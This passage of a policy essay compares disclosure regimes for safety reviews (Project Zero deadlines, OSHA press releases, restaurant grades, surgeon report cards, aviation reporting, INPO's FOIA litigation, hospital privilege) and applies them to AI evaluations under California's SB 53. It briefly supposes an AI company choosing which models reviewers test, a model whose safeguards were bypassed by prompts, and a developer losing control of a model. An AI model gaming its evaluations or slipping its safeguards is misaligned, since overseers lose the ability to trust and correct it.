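A deadline is useful only if the firm can fix the problem in the time allowed. Petrel's maker can rewrite a few lines of code in 90 days. Changing how thousands of auditors behave takes longer, so the PCAOB accepts reasonable progress. That flexibility is necessary, but it makes the deadline less definite.

Someone also has to judge whether the problem has been fixed. Project Zero can run its original attack against the patched program to see whether it still works, though a patch may block that attack but not a close variation. The PCAOB needs staff, a Board and an appeals process to decide. At INPO, the final judges would be the members' own chief executives, who might hesitate to expose a colleague because their own plants could be exposed later.

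Finally, the firm has to believe that the reviewer will publish. Project Zero showed Apple and Microsoft that it would, but publishing an unpatched flaw can hurt the product's users more than its maker. If a finder always relented to protect users, makers would soon ignore the deadline. Fear of a lawsuit also weakens a finder's threat to publish. In July 2026, American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies published joint guidance for makers on running disclosure programs, including wording that promises researchers legal protection.

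The PCAOB has repeatedly published criticisms of the largest firms, so its threat to do so is credible, but the threat doesn't seem to frighten them much.

### Flaws that nobody can repair

Some flaws will never get a patch. The maker of an old factory controller may have gone out of business, or the flaw may be built into a chip. The article Schneier highlighted warns of growing risks from old systems that no longer have support. Publishing the full details when the 90 days end would give attackers instructions, and the factory would have no patch to install. Keeping the whole finding secret would be little better, because the factory's owner would keep trusting the controller.

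The finder can instead publish a warning without explaining how to carry out the attack. Owners only need to know which controller is affected, how serious the danger is and how to reduce it, for instance by disconnecting the device from the internet or replacing it. If the finder or a government agency can identify the owners, it can warn them privately before telling the public.

The deadline can then apply to these protective steps. The maker, if it still exists, might have 90 days to write instructions for isolating the device, after which the finder would publish the warning whether or not the instructions were ready. The finder would keep the method of attack confidential until few of the controllers remained in use. An AI model's dangerous ability poses a similar problem when the company can restrict access to it but cannot remove it.

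Somebody still has to check how many controllers are left. If nobody has that job, the method will probably stay secret indefinitely, like the names of the utilities whose old devices accept only four-character passwords.

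## Whether secrecy brings candor and publicity deters

INPO predicts that publishing its findings would make plant staff less open, while FINRA predicts that publication will deter misconduct. Neither has tested its prediction, and the studies of FINRA's records had no comparison group of brokers whose records were not public. There is better evidence from factories, restaurants, hospitals and airlines, though more of it concerns deterrence than candor.

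### What a press release does to the neighbors

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces federal workplace safety rules, but it and its state counterparts inspect fewer than one in a hundred workplaces each year. In May 2009, OSHA headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases, which described the violations in detail, to local newspapers and trade magazines.

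Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure how publicity affects other companies. Suppose OSHA fines one bakery $39,000 and another, in a different town, $41,000. The two are probably about equally dangerous, because inspectors calculate fines by a set method and the companies didn't know about the cutoff. But the second is more likely to appear in the newspaper. If OSHA later finds fewer violations at other factories near the second bakery than near the first, publicity is the likely reason.

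OSHA applied its press release rule loosely. In Johnson's early draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only about 26 percentage points. Workplaces in the same sector and within five kilometers of a company just above the cutoff averaged 0.45 fewer violations than those near a company just below it. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the estimated effect of an actual release, about 1.7 fewer violations, which is a 73 percent reduction from the average of 2.36 without one.

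The effect weakened with distance. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports a reduction of about 36 percent within 10 kilometers and 30 percent within 50.

Johnson's best-known result is that one press release improves compliance as much as 210 inspections. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* explains the calculation. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA inspected about 311 other workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometers, and violations were down by about 30 percent. Earlier research had found that an inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent. The release therefore did roughly two-thirds as much for each of the 311 workplaces as an inspection would have, equivalent to about 210 inspections in total. This figure depends heavily on the size of the area counted. The 2017 draft put it at 40 or more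 because it counted only workplaces within five kilometers.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release. The study's design mostly addresses this objection, because companies on either side of the cutoff faced the same economy and rules, and the effect disappeared when Johnson tried arbitrary cutoffs. Foulke also doubted that the effect would last, but in the draft it lasted for the full three years that Johnson followed. His stronger objection was that a company with 100 minor violations and a small fine would get no press release.

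A drop in violations could also mean that companies had become better at hiding them, so Johnson looked at accidents that killed someone or put at least three workers in the hospital, which are hard to hide. In the draft, workplaces near a company just above the cutoff had 47 percent fewer of these accidents, an implausibly large drop. Crossing the cutoff made a release only about a quarter more likely, so if releases caused the whole drop, each would have prevented more accidents than those workplaces normally had. Publicity probably did reduce injuries, but this estimate must be partly due to chance.

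### Who has to be watching

Workplaces improved only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson's explanation is that workers can use news about a dangerous employer to demand better conditions, but only if they have some bargaining power. Johnson's slides, *Regulation by Shaming* (2022), add that the effect was larger where local newspapers were healthy. Publicity seems to deter when the people it reaches can put pressure on the firm. Investors can leave a broker, but a household can't easily leave its electric utility, so naming utilities should deter less unless state regulators or others act on the names.

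In the draft, Johnson also tested whether companies learned anything specific from the releases. If they had, they would have improved most on the rules that the publicized company had broken, but they improved at least as much on other rules. This suggests that much of the deterrence comes from the prospect of exposure, so a short notice naming the company might deter nearly as well as a full report. Compliance officers may still learn from detailed accounts of a competitor's failure, as FINRA argued in 2013.

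Two features of the OSHA case limit how well it applies to peer reviewers. OSHA already posted its inspection results online, where Johnson got the data, so the study compares widely noticed publicity with little-noticed publicity, not with secrecy. The study also did not measure whether managers or workers told inspectors less once a large fine could put the company in the newspaper. If they did, some of the recorded fall in violations occurred because inspectors learned of fewer of them.

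### Letter grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are a closer comparison to publishing INPO's ratings. County inspectors had scored restaurant kitchens for years, but customers had no grade to see. In November 1997, a television station aired hidden-camera footage of some kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows.

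In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie found that the grades raised hygiene scores by about 5 percent. Before the change, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterward, a restaurant with an A took in about 5 percent more than it would have with a B. Because higher scores might only reflect more generous inspectors, Jin and Leslie also counted hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

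Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited that last number in 61 percent of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. But when the three researchers extended the hospital data from five years to 26, the data no longer supported the result. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began. Illness then dropped across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading, and Jin and Leslie's method showed the same apparent benefit in those counties.

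In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) conceded that the decline in Los Angeles was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved restaurants in neighboring counties, for example if a chain raised its standards everywhere. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found none that were significant. Grades may still have an effect, however. A few outbreaks cause most of these illnesses, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of their paper, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, that the better designs could miss even a substantial effect.

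Nobody in this exchange disputed that the grades affected customers' spending or that scores rose, but whether the kitchens became safer remains in doubt.

### Inspectors who protect the grade

By 2003, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A had grown from 58 to 83 percent, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Some of that increase probably came from lenient scoring by inspectors. They start from 100 points and deduct for each violation, and a suspicious number of restaurants score exactly 90, the minimum for an A.

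Makofske (2020) pointed out in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* that publishing the grade without the score makes this worse. One point makes little difference to a customer who can see the score, but it can drop the restaurant below an A. INPO's five-point rating would create the same temptation if INPO published it.

The county tried to fix the problem in 2017 by taking off three more points when a restaurant had more than one four-point violation. Inspectors can record some violations as either two points or four, depending on severity. Under the new rule, a restaurant with two four-point violations and no others scores 89 instead of 92 and loses its A. If the inspector records one as a two-point violation, the restaurant scores 94. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, compared inspections in which the new rule put the letter grade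 at stake with similar ones in which it did not. Where the grade was at stake, inspectors became 46 percent more likely, in relative terms, to choose the smaller deduction.

The inspectors who were most lenient when a grade was at risk seemed to be stricter than their colleagues the rest of the time, so the county couldn't solve the problem just by removing lenient inspectors. The leniency is good evidence for part of INPO's argument, that reviewers themselves become less candid when the public will see the result. These inspectors were public employees who didn't expect the restaurant to inspect them the next year. INPO's borrowed reviewers may well meet the same people again, so they would presumably feel more pressure.

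### Surgeons who turned away the sick

A firm can also improve its published record by avoiding difficult work. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things that aren't in the state's database. Surgeons could therefore improve their rates by declining patients who were sicker than the data indicated.

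*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. The study followed everyone who reached a hospital with a heart attack as well as those who had the surgery, so its figures included patients whom surgeons turned away.

After the report cards came out, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than before, relative to those in other states. Their hospital use in the year before surgery fell by about 4 to 5 percent. Heart attack patients as a whole had not become healthier, so the difference came from which patients surgeons chose. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all of the increase was among healthier patients.

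Among sicker patients, the share who returned to the hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent, and more had another heart attack. In one of two versions of the analysis, their death rate rose by about 0.8 points. Spending also rose. So the published death rate for surgery could improve while heart patients as a group fared worse.

There were gains too. Very ill patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which are probably better at difficult cases. Other researchers had found dramatic improvements in New York's surgical results, though their studies covered only patients who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues drew conclusions only about the first few years, and hospitals may have improved later. But a survey that the study cites supports its finding. In that survey, 63 percent of heart surgeons said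 the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and people rarely invent such an unflattering admission.

Private scores might avoid distorting the choice of patients, but they might also fail to improve quality. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores* (2012), this study and a later one show that report cards change both only when the public can see them. Hospitals, however, had nothing like INPO's meeting of chief executives to give private scores consequences.

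An AI company has more room to behave like the surgeons if it can choose which models an outside reviewer tests, whereas Cedar Bend can't swap its reactor for an easier one.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The longest American experiment in whether secrecy brings candor is in aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in northern Virginia and killed 92 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded the next year with a program for pilots and others to report dangerous incidents, including their own mistakes, but it received few reports. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) attributes the shortage partly to an earlier FAA study of near-collisions, whose participants believed that the agency had manipulated or left out the data they gave it.

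In 1976, the FAA gave the job of handling the reports to NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots. NASA's staff read each report, telephoned the reporter if they needed more detail, and then removed everything that could identify the person, ideally within 72 hours. They destroyed the original after 45 days. They also left out the names of airlines and the models of aircraft, because pilots' and other aviation groups had demanded this in return for telling their members to take part.

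As a second protection for reporters, the FAA generally gave up its right to discipline anyone involved in an incident that was reported within five days. But NASA passed reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. In cases of recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct, the FAA could not use the report but could still punish people on evidence it found elsewhere.

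NASA published studies and sent out alerts that gave the public the lessons without the names. One alert led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick when wet. INPO handles event reports similarly, except that outsiders could ask for NASA's results.

The FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the "blanket immunity" in 1979 because it was interfering with enforcement. The head of a pilots' association told Congress that this would be "a return to ignorance", and Bond settled for a compromise. The terms today are narrower than in 1976. According to Dyer's *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*, a person has ten days to report an unintentional violation that is not a crime. The FAA can still find that the person broke a rule but can't impose a penalty, and each person can use this protection only once every five years.

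### How much of the case for candor is testimony

The transfer of the reporting system from the FAA to NASA is the closest this history comes to a test. The FAA had received few reports, and in 1979 an advisory committee praised NASA's system for increasing the number. But the relaunch combined a trusted recipient, the endorsement of pilots' groups, anonymity and a waiver of discipline, so nobody can say which of them persuaded pilots to report. The committee also included representatives of the groups that benefited from immunity. When it asked whether the system had made flying safer, those groups mostly said yes, while the FAA mostly said no.

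The president of a business aviation association claimed that immunity produced "absolute candor" while asking Congress to keep it. The FAA's testimony deserves more weight because the agency had reasons to want the names of people who filed reports. It had concluded from its near-collision program that people's willingness to report depended heavily on whether the agency could keep them anonymous.

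Even if all of this is right, it concerns anonymity and protection from punishment for individuals. INPO asks for broader secrecy, covering how an entire plant performed. A technician at Cedar Bend might talk freely about the valves if the reviewer promised never to reveal who mentioned them, even if the public later learned that the plant had a valve problem. Aviation's experience supports protecting the technician more than it supports secrecy for the company.

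For peer reviewers, the evidence on candor is testimony, mostly from INPO's officials and FINRA's member firms, who have a stake in the answer. In the long dispute over INPO's reports, a court wanted to hear from staff themselves. Reviewers could gather better evidence by recording how they first learned of each fault. If INPO published ratings for some plants and not others, it could then compare how often findings in each group began with a remark from a member of staff, such as a technician.

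### A small model of the trade-off

Some arithmetic helps to show how much deterrence publicity would need to provide. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a firm has N faults. Its staff volunteer a share c of them, and the reviewer finds a share d of the rest unaided. Then N(1 − c)(1 − d) faults stay hidden.

Suppose there are 100 faults, and staff volunteer 60 of them when findings are confidential. The reviewer finds 20 percent of the other 40, which leaves 32 hidden. If publicity cuts the number volunteered to 30, the reviewer finds 20 percent of the other 70, and 56 stay hidden. Publicity would then have to prevent 43 percent of faults from arising to leave no more hidden than secrecy does.

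If the reviewer can find 90 percent of faults unaided, only 4 stay hidden under secrecy and 7 under publicity. The break-even point is still 43 percent, because the reviewer's skill reduces both numbers in the same proportion. But the choice between them matters much less, since it affects 3 faults instead of 24.

This assumes that firms repair every fault the reviewer learns about, and Peach Bottom shows that they may not. Suppose firms repair only 80 percent of known faults under secrecy but all of them under publicity. With the weaker reviewer, 68 faults are known under secrecy, and 13.6 of them go unrepaired. Adding the 32 hidden faults gives a total of 45.6 unrepaired, against 56 under publicity. The break-even falls to about 19 percent.

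| Share the reviewer finds unaided | Share of known faults repaired under secrecy | Faults left under secrecy | Faults left under publicity, before deterrence | Share publicity must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 32 | 56 | 43% |
| 90% | 100% | 4 | 7 | 43% |
| 20% | 80% | 45.6 | 56 | 19% |
| 90% | 80% | 23.2 | 7 | None |

If firms don't fix every fault that is found, publishing findings works better than keeping them confidential when the reviewer is good enough at finding faults, even if publicity deters nobody. On these numbers, the reviewer must be able to find about 47 percent of the faults that firms don't volunteer. Candor is therefore most valuable where reviewers can't find much on their own, and secrecy is hardest to defend where they can find problems but can't get firms to fix them.

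Conditional release does well here if staff trust it. If a deadline made firms repair everything, the weaker reviewer would do worse than under permanent secrecy only if the volunteered share fell from 60 percent to below 43 percent.

Johnson's results are only suggestive here, because OSHA's findings were never secret and its inspectors don't depend on candor in the way INPO's do. A 30 percent reduction, his figure for workplaces within 50 kilometers, would justify publicity if firms neglect a fifth of known faults under secrecy, but not if they repair them all.

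### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model treats all faults as equally serious and equally hard to find. In practice, the faults that staff stop mentioning may be those a visitor would never notice, such as valves that a crew adjusts by feel. Publicity would then hide more than 56 faults. But workers who see that publicity gets results might volunteer more information, as some of Johnson's unionized workers may have done.

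The model also assumes an honest reviewer. Suppose a reviewer whose findings will be public behaves like the Los Angeles inspectors and lets a quarter of the 44 known faults pass without repair. That leaves 67 faults instead of 56, and the break-even rises from 19 to 32 percent. If a firm avoided difficult work, as the surgeons did, its own record would look better, so the model would not include the harm.

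Lessons for other firms are also missing. If five other plants have the same valve problem as Cedar Bend, privately warning them could prevent more trouble than any change in Cedar Bend's own behavior.

The model's largest omission is that publishing a fault can help attackers. It treats a fault as equally harmful whoever knows about it, which is reasonable for a mislabeled valve but not for a utility's four-character password. Publishing that one fault before the utility can protect the device could do more damage than all the hidden faults combined.

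## What happens to a confidential report once a government holds it

INPO has sent its event reports to the NRC since 1982, on the condition that the agency does not pass them on. But once the NRC had copies, the Freedom of Information Act applied to them. In 1984, Critical Mass, the Public Citizen project that compared INPO's documents with the NRC's assessments, asked for the reports, and the agency refused. The lawsuit lasted eight years and nearly produced evidence from the staff whom reviewers interview, which the debate over candor still lacks.

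### What Critical Mass asked for

The documents disputed in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991) were event reports, not plant evaluations. The D.C. Circuit described how INPO told the industry about a significant event and its possible causes, then sometimes followed up with broader recommendations on how to design and run plants. INPO also sent reminders about smaller maintenance problems. Its analysts relied partly on interviews with working-level staff who knew about the event.

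Many people could already read these reports. INPO sent them to all its members, the members' insurer, suppliers and foreign utilities, and occasionally to consultants. Under a notice in each report, recipients could make up to ten copies for their own use but could not publish the contents without INPO's agreement.

Exemption 4 covers "confidential" commercial information, but the act does not define the word. Since 1974, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had used a two-part test from a case about businesses in national parks. Information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information later, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. Nobody argued that publication would hurt INPO competitively, so the dispute was over whether the government would lose useful information.

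### The missing testimony

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Reg. Com'n* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the NRC. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson accepted that the agency could force INPO's members to hand over the reports. But he thought it better for the agency to receive them voluntarily, because compulsion would do less to encourage candor, accuracy and timeliness.

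A divided appeals panel reversed him in 1987. INPO had said only that it would stop giving the reports to the NRC voluntarily. It had not threatened to stop writing them or sending them to its members, and the NRC conceded that it had ample authority to demand them. The panel sent the case back so that the NRC could show that publication would make the reports worse or hamper the agency's work in some other way.

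The NRC and INPO responded with sworn statements from their officials, who said the reports were valuable because they explained the root causes of events, which often involved human error. INPO learned about those errors by encouraging staff to criticize themselves and their colleagues.

Critical Mass had no witnesses, but it had some good arguments. Plants already filed public event reports with the NRC that often revealed human error, and the NRC and INPO conceded that these were truthful as far as they went. Workers also had more reason to fear their employer than to fear the public, and their employer already received INPO's reports. INPO replied that its reports never led to discipline.

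In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia again ruled for the NRC. Jackson accepted that candor would suffer because both the NRC and INPO believed it would. He doubted that even "a parade of witnesses" could settle the question in advance. He predicted that if the reports became public, INPO would make the agency fight for them, and the two would become "wary allies" at best.

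The appeals panel rejected this reasoning in April 1991. If the threat of a fight were enough to justify withholding a report, Judge Harry Edwards wrote, anyone who volunteered valuable information could dictate whether the public saw it. Edwards also found "absolutely no testimony from working-level employees" about candor, and he dismissed the officials' statements as self-interested speculation. The record did not show whether the staff knew who received INPO's reports. The panel asked for statements from staff whom INPO had interviewed, details of how widely the reports circulated, and evidence that staff knew about the limits on circulation and relied on them.

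Jackson was right that workers can't reliably predict how they would behave under a different rule. But the panel had also asked a factual question, whether technicians knew that INPO kept its reports from the public. If they didn't, that secrecy could not have been why they spoke freely. The panel noted that the reports did not name their sources, although INPO's executive vice president had testified that an informed reader could sometimes work out who was involved. INPO might have protected those workers by removing identifying details, without hiding the event.

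### The full court changes the test

Nobody took that testimony. The NRC and INPO asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it agreed, vacating the panel's decision. In August 1992, the full court ruled for the NRC, seven to four, according to the Justice Department's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992).

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit kept the two-part test of confidentiality for information that a firm must give the government, but adopted an easier test for information that a firm volunteers. Volunteered information is confidential if the firm does not normally make that kind of material public.

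Buckley called it common sense that people will stop cooperating with a government that betrays their confidences. Under the new rule, an agency had to prove only that the provider usually kept such information private, as INPO did. It no longer had to prove that publication would reduce candor in a particular case. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1993.

Critical Mass had warned that agencies and industries could use this rule to hide information the agency had the power to compel, by arranging for the industry to volunteer it. It alleged that this had already happened. The NRC, it said, had planned to expand mandatory reporting greatly until INPO agreed to run a voluntary system and share the results.

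The court replied that nothing in the act requires an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible, and it saw no reason to interfere with the NRC's judgment about how best to get the information it needed. That is a reasonable reading of the statute, which gives people access to an agency's records but doesn't govern which records the agency collects. The objection still has force as policy, because an agency that relies on voluntary reports gets frank information without having to write a regulation, and outsiders can't use the reports to check whether it acted on what it learned.

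Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the appeals court, similarly argued in her dissent that the act exists to show how agencies do their jobs, and that the reports, together with the NRC's response to them, would have shown how well the agency was overseeing safety. She also objected that a firm could now make a category of information confidential just by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, without a judge asking whether the custom was reasonable.

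One of Ginsburg's examples was a case about silicone breast implants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been given animal test results and surveys of consumer complaints voluntarily, and a court applying the old test had held that Exemption 4 did not protect them. The new test would make it easier for the agency to withhold them because they reflected badly on the product, and companies don't customarily publish such information.

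### Argus Leader and the meaning of "confidential"

Courts kept applying the two-part test to compelled information until 2019, when the Supreme Court rejected it in a case about food stamps. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating store received from the program every year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the amounts.

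The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* reports that after a two-day trial, a judge found the predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered the Agriculture Department to release the figures. The department decided not to appeal, but a grocers' trade group did. The Supreme Court ruled for the group six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

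Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "confidential" means private or secret, and that the statute does not mention competitive harm. Commercial information qualifies as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. He also saw no good reason to define the word differently for volunteered and compelled information.

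Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business. He feared that the public would lose information for reasons such as "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia". Ginsburg's 1992 dissent had quoted Breyer's earlier warning about officials who find it easiest to call everything confidential.

After this ruling, a report that an agency demands can be as confidential as one that a firm volunteers, so agencies and firms have less need for the kind of arrangement Critical Mass complained about.

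### What a promise of confidentiality is worth

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the government must promise confidentiality for Exemption 4 to apply, but the Justice Department advises agencies to consider whether they made such a promise. A promise can be explicit, as in a letter or regulation, or implied by a long history of protecting similar records. An agency can also tell firms in advance, such as on a reporting form, that it will publish what they submit. The information then loses its confidential status when the agency receives it.

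A promise of openness has to be specific to defeat a company's claim that its documents are confidential. After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, a passengers' group asked for the documents that the Federal Aviation Administration had relied on when it recertified the plane. The agency had promised transparency, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". The Justice Department's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023) reports that the D.C. Circuit considered these statements too general to defeat Boeing's claim. The agency could also redact its own comments, because they would have revealed what Boeing had told it.

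A promise of secrecy helps but does not guarantee that a report will stay confidential. In 1991, NRC staff told GAO that their agreement with INPO could not be relied on to prevent disclosure and they would release INPO's reports if the law required it. Under a 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act, an agency can withhold information under an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release.

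Courts disagree about what that interest is. Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, compares their answers. A federal judge in California held that Exemption 4 protects privacy itself. On that view, disclosure always does harm and the amendment adds nothing. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the agency must show harm to the firm's commercial or financial interests. Varadarajan finds this far more sensible, though it is still a modest hurdle. The science writer who brought that case received more than 45,000 pages about a drug's approval, but the court let the FDA keep its redactions because the agency had explained the likely commercial harm in reasonable detail.

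The information must also be commercial. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit considered a request for the names of companies that had supplied the government with an execution drug. The court held that information must itself concern trade or profit to be commercial, and that the prospect of bad publicity is not enough. INPO's reports counted as commercial in 1992, but a requester could now argue that a technician's account of a mistake has little to do with trade.

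### A dangerous-capability finding in a federal file

Suppose Tarn, a fictional AI company, gives a federal agency an outside reviewer's report finding that an unreleased model can break into well-defended company networks. If Tarn keeps such reports private and the agency promised confidentiality, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act probably covers most of the report. But if Tarn routinely publishes its models' scores on the same tests, it will have trouble claiming that the scores are confidential, because courts can consider a company's own habits. The agency must also release any part of the report that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

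The bare conclusion that the model is dangerous is harder to classify. Tarn could argue that it describes a product the company plans to sell. A requester could answer that Tarn is mainly worried about bad publicity, which is not enough under the execution-drug ruling.

Exemption 4 is also poorly suited to information hazards, because it protects Tarn's business rather than the people an attacker might harm. The prompts that got the model past its safeguards might help a criminal even if they have no value to Tarn's competitors. To withhold them with confidence, the agency might need a different exemption, such as the one for classified information or the ones FERC used for utilities. Exemption 4 can also cover findings that the public urgently needs, since the act, as the Second Circuit noted in the drug case, has no exception for disclosures that would serve public health.

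If federal employees test the model themselves, Exemption 4 protects their conclusions only where they would reveal information from Tarn, though other exemptions may still apply. Jackson noted this oddity in 1990, when he wrote that if the NRC's own investigators had written INPO's reports from the same interviews, the agency could probably have withheld them under Exemption 5, which covers certain internal government documents.

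### Courts, Congress and whistleblowers

Exemption 4 lets an agency refuse a request under the act, but it does not stop a court from ordering someone to produce the same document. If an accident at Cedar Bend injured a worker, the worker could sue and ask the plant's owner for INPO's reports during discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. The judge could limit who saw them, but some of the contents might still come out in open court.

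INPO's findings could also be disclosed in nuclear licensing hearings. NRC staff told GAO in 1991 that all parties had to disclose new information that was relevant and material to a disputed issue. A utility would therefore have had to disclose an INPO finding on that issue, and a party could have subpoenaed INPO. The staff did not know of any hearing where a disputed safety issue had been the subject of an INPO report. But someone has to raise the issue first, and opponents who can't read INPO's reports may not know what to raise.

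The Freedom of Information Act explicitly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. A committee can ask for a report, subpoena it if the agency refuses, and publish what it learns, even if the agency promised the reviewer confidentiality.

An employee may also disclose a finding that the company has ignored. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some employees of AI companies from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. The protected employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside reviewer is not an employee, so what it may disclose depends largely on its contract.

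These routes weaken the case that a records exemption guarantees candor. The technician at Cedar Bend would be just as embarrassed to see her remark in a trial transcript as in a document the NRC released.

### A stronger shield for hospitals

Congress can give reviewers' reports much broader protection, as it did for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Jackson had already compared INPO's reports to the proceedings of hospital committees that review colleagues' cases, and had compared plants' public event reports to patients' medical records.

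Suppose a nurse nearly gives a patient ten times the intended dose. The hospital asks her what happened and sends her account, with its own analysis, to a patient safety organization, a federally listed body that studies such reports. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 calls this material patient safety work product. In general, a patient's lawyer can't obtain it through discovery or a subpoena, and a government agency that receives it can't release it under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it in violation of the act risks a fine.

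This privilege avoids several of the problems with Exemption 4. The hospital does not have to show that the nurse's account is commercial, or that publishing it would hurt business. The protection also applies in court. The patient safety organization can still share lessons with other hospitals after removing information that identifies the people and hospitals involved.

The act does not cover medical records or other original records, so the patient's chart remains available. It also does not cover information the hospital collects or keeps separately from its reporting to the organization. A judge in a criminal case can order the release of protected information after reading it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, and that this evidence is material and not reasonably available elsewhere.

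Disputes arise when a hospital uses the same document both for its own analysis and to satisfy a regulator. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the federal act to withhold adverse incident reports that state law required it to create. Otherwise, hospitals could have hidden required records by sending them to a patient safety organization. Critical Mass had a similar fear, that voluntary reporting would replace compulsory reporting.

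A similar privilege for AI reviewers could protect what a company's engineers said in interviews while leaving test results and incident records available. Congress adopted the hospital act on much the same theory that INPO advances, so the act is not evidence that such a privilege would make engineers more candid.

### What California publishes and what it keeps

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish some safety information and report some to the state. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers covered by the law must publish a risk management framework and a report on each new frontier model before they make it available to others. They must also send catastrophic-risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents to the California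 Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Some of these duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer's report on a new model must summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require the company to publish the evaluators' own reports. The company may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. This is better than redacting without explanation, but the company makes the first decision about what to remove.

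California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The legislature exempted these reports from the state's public-records act, along with whistleblowers' reports and assessments of risk from models that companies use internally. The state can share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the state's emergency office must also publish a yearly summary of incidents that does not identify the companies.

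If California passes an incident report to a federal agency, the state exemption does not apply to that agency, which would need a federal exemption to refuse a request for the report. It could try Exemption 4, because courts treat nearly everyone outside the federal government, including a state, as a "person" who can supply confidential information.

The reviewer's finding that Tarn's model broke into a practice network during a test would probably not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law generally reserves that term for events such as an injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The finding should instead contribute to Tarn's risk assessment. If Tarn releases the model, it must publish a summary of that assessment, possibly with redactions. If Tarn keeps the model for internal use, it sends a summary only to the emergency office, through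 what the California Legislature describes as a confidential channel.

That gap matters because a model can be dangerous before its release. Someone might steal it, or it might cause damage while the company uses it for research. *California SB 53* (2025) states an intent to increase transparency, but the new information about models that stay inside the company goes mainly to the government.

### New York and Illinois

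New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York may therefore learn of an incident well before California does. Unless a more specific provision applies, New York's general public-records law protects a company's information only if it is a trade secret or its release would cause substantial competitive injury. This test resembles the one the Supreme Court rejected for federal records, so the same report could be harder for New York to withhold than for a federal agency.

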